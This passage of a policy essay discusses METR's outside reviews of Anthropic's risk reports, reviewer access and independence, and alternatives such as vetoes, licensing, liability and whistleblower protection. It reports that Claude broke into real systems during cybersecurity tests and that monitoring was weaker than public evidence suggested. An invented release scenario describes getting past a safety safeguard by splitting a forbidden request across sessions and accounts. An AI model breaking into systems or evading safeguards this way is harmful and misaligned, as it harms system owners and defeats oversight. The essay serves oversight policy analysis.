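METR's 20 October review of another part of the August risk report is a good test of what outside experts can do with limited access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

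Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and to a much lesser extent because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. A conclusion that depends on a model's limited abilities can't be reused when the company decides what to do with a more capable one.

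METR was harsher about the argument. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After reading examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The public could not have learned that from the published report. METR could not describe the examples, but it could tell readers which conclusion they supported, and this may be the most useful thing an outside reviewer can do with secret evidence. It would also help when a lab has to answer an objection about monitoring, as OpenAI's executives did, with details it cannot publish.

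METR has since had better access. In October Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team (Akinai, 2026, *Anthropic gives six METR evaluators employee-level access*). Anthropic also provided laptops and desks, and gave up any veto over METR's risk analysis. With high access to non-public data, METR came closer to disagreeing with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

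Outside review can also help before the reviewer has read anything. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while gathering material to send to METR, the outside reviewer, staff found a fourth case in a set of records the search had missed. The company then searched 481 million records and found no others as serious. This is one case, and Anthropic might have found the missing set anyway, but it fits the evidence that people check their work more carefully when they expect an informed reader.

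METR's reviews were slow. The August report described the company's models as of 15 July, and the reviews of it appeared 97 and 113 days later. METR's review of the February report came out on 8 May, three weeks after Anthropic had replaced Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7. Reviews this slow can improve the next risk report, but they come too late to help anyone decide whether to stop a release.

METR's independence is a bigger concern. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges says that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw, that it has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators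 to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

METR has criticised Anthropic's reports, which is evidence that these ties have not silenced it. The ties could still affect which questions it asks or how much doubt it will tolerate, and criticising a company's reasoning is easier than reporting that its product is dangerous. The objection that labs can revoke access is harder to answer. A law could give reviewers a right to see the file, let the regulator choose them, and fund them through a levy on all large labs. Their social ties would be harder to regulate, because the people who understand these models best have often worked with the people who build them.

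The reviews also had a different subject from the proposed duty. METR assessed the company's case for its own conclusion, part of a 186-page report in August, and was not asked to judge the company's reply to a particular employee. A reply to one objection would be much shorter, so a reviewer could probably assess it in days. METR has at times seen internal criticism too. For its March review of a report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received passages missing from the public version and a draft of the company's internal review.

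### One release, from objection to review

Suppose that a lab plans to release a model on Monday 14 June 2027. The lab, the model and every number here are invented.

On 3 May, before the final tests, the lab sends the regulator a list of five reviewers. It also says it will delay the release if testers get past the model's cybersecurity safeguard in more than 5% of attempts. By 24 May, the testers have succeeded in 8 of 200 attempts, or 4%, so the release stays on schedule.

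On 27 May one of the five reviewers objects because all eight successes came from a single method, which the testers had tried only 40 times, so it works 20% of the time. The method splits a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces and spreads them over several sessions. She asks the lab to hold the model back until the safeguard can examine sessions together.

The lab replies on 1 June that the overall rate is below its limit. The rules allow her one response, and on 3 June she points out that an attacker would not choose a method at random. On 8 June the chief executive decides to go ahead, for different reasons, and sends the regulator the full file and a new draft answer, which relies on a daily limit for each account. On 11 June the regulator notes that the draft does not cover people who open several accounts. The lab adds a sentence about them and publishes this statement on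 14 June.

> One of our reviewers asked us to delay this model until we had fixed a weakness in its cybersecurity safeguard. We are releasing it today without the fix. Our testers got past the safeguard in 8 of 200 attempts. All eight successes used one method, which the testers tried 40 times. The regulator has seen the details of that method, and we are withholding them from the public until 19 July, when we expect to finish the fix. We considered waiting five weeks, or removing the model's security features until then. We decided against both because customers use these features to repair their own software, and because a competitor already sells a model with similar abilities. Until the fix is ready, each account can run at most ten security sessions a day. Someone with many accounts could get round this limit, and we expect to catch only some of those who try. We will switch the security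 features off if we confirm a break-in that used this method, or if we miss the 19 July deadline.

The regulator adds a line confirming that the missing details would not change a reader's view of the risk, but it does not say whether it agrees with the release.

The lab finishes the fix on 19 July, and the regulator publishes the full objection a week later. On 14 September outside experts report on the decision. They found that the method worked in only 3 of 200 attempts after the fix, and that nobody had confirmed a break-in. But they also found 12 accounts, all paid for with the same card, that together had run 90 security sessions on one day in June without the lab noticing. The experts cannot tell whether the owner was an attacker or a busy customer, and they disagree about whether the lab should have waited. The lab has until 14 October to reply.

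Because of the duty, customers learned about the method that worked one time in five, and the lab had a public deadline for the fix. Without it, the lab could have truthfully told the public that its safeguard had failed in only 4% of tests, within the limit it had set itself. The duty did not delay this release or change the decision, and the experts could not settle whether the decision was right. The disclosure also meant that possible attackers could know about a weakness for five weeks, though not its details, and some labs would consider that too great a risk.

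### Other ways to get the same protection

A safety veto would let someone stop a release. OpenAI already has one, having agreed during the California and Delaware attorneys general's 2025 review of its restructuring that its Safety and Security Committee could halt a release. A veto works better than a duty to publish reasons when the objector is right and the leaders are stubborn. But it gives the final decision to people who can also be wrong, and it makes control over their appointment much more valuable. A committee member may also hesitate to block a product worth billions of dollars over a doubt that a reviewer would readily put in a memo. A veto and a duty to publish can work together if the committee receives every overruled objection in time to act on it.

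Under licensing, a government agency would have to approve each powerful model before release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a licensing agency to the US Senate in 2023. Anthropic's policy includes the related idea that third parties should decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are good enough. Unlike a duty to answer objections, licensing would protect the public even when nobody inside the lab objected.

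Having an agency approve or reject models would also require much more of the government. Cotra describes the science of measuring whether an AI system might escape human control as being at an early stage, with no settled methods, and notes that companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could verify. An agency that had to decide now would be substituting its own opaque judgement for the lab's. Published objections and answers would give it worked cases from which to write standards.

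Politics is a further obstacle. In October 2026 the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, because it seemed to set "an enormously high bar" for the government to block a model. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei conceded the company could have handled the matter better. A strict licensing law may take a long time to pass if even a developer that recommends that outsiders judge safety arguments would restrict the government's power to act on them.

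Under liability, the lab makes the decision and pays for any harm that results. This needs no regulator, and it rewards companies for real safety instead of good explanations. But a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that exceeds its value, so its leaders have too little reason to prevent one. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes, so that companies pay before a catastrophe happens. Publishing objections would help courts recognise those near misses, but it would also make labs more reluctant to write frankly. A rule that kept the lab's reasons out of court might reduce that reluctance, but it would weaken liability in the cases where the reasons were worst. Lawmakers who want both frank publication and strong liability would have to decide which matters more.

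Stronger whistleblower protection is the cheapest of these policies, and the duty would not work well without it. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect US AI workers who report serious dangers or breaches of federal law. This protection lets an employee speak, but the company can still say nothing in reply, and the employee has to decide alone whether a danger is serious enough to risk a career. A duty to answer would make disagreement a routine part of each release. Objectors would still need to be free to tell the regulator, and if necessary the public, that the company's published answer had misrepresented the problem.
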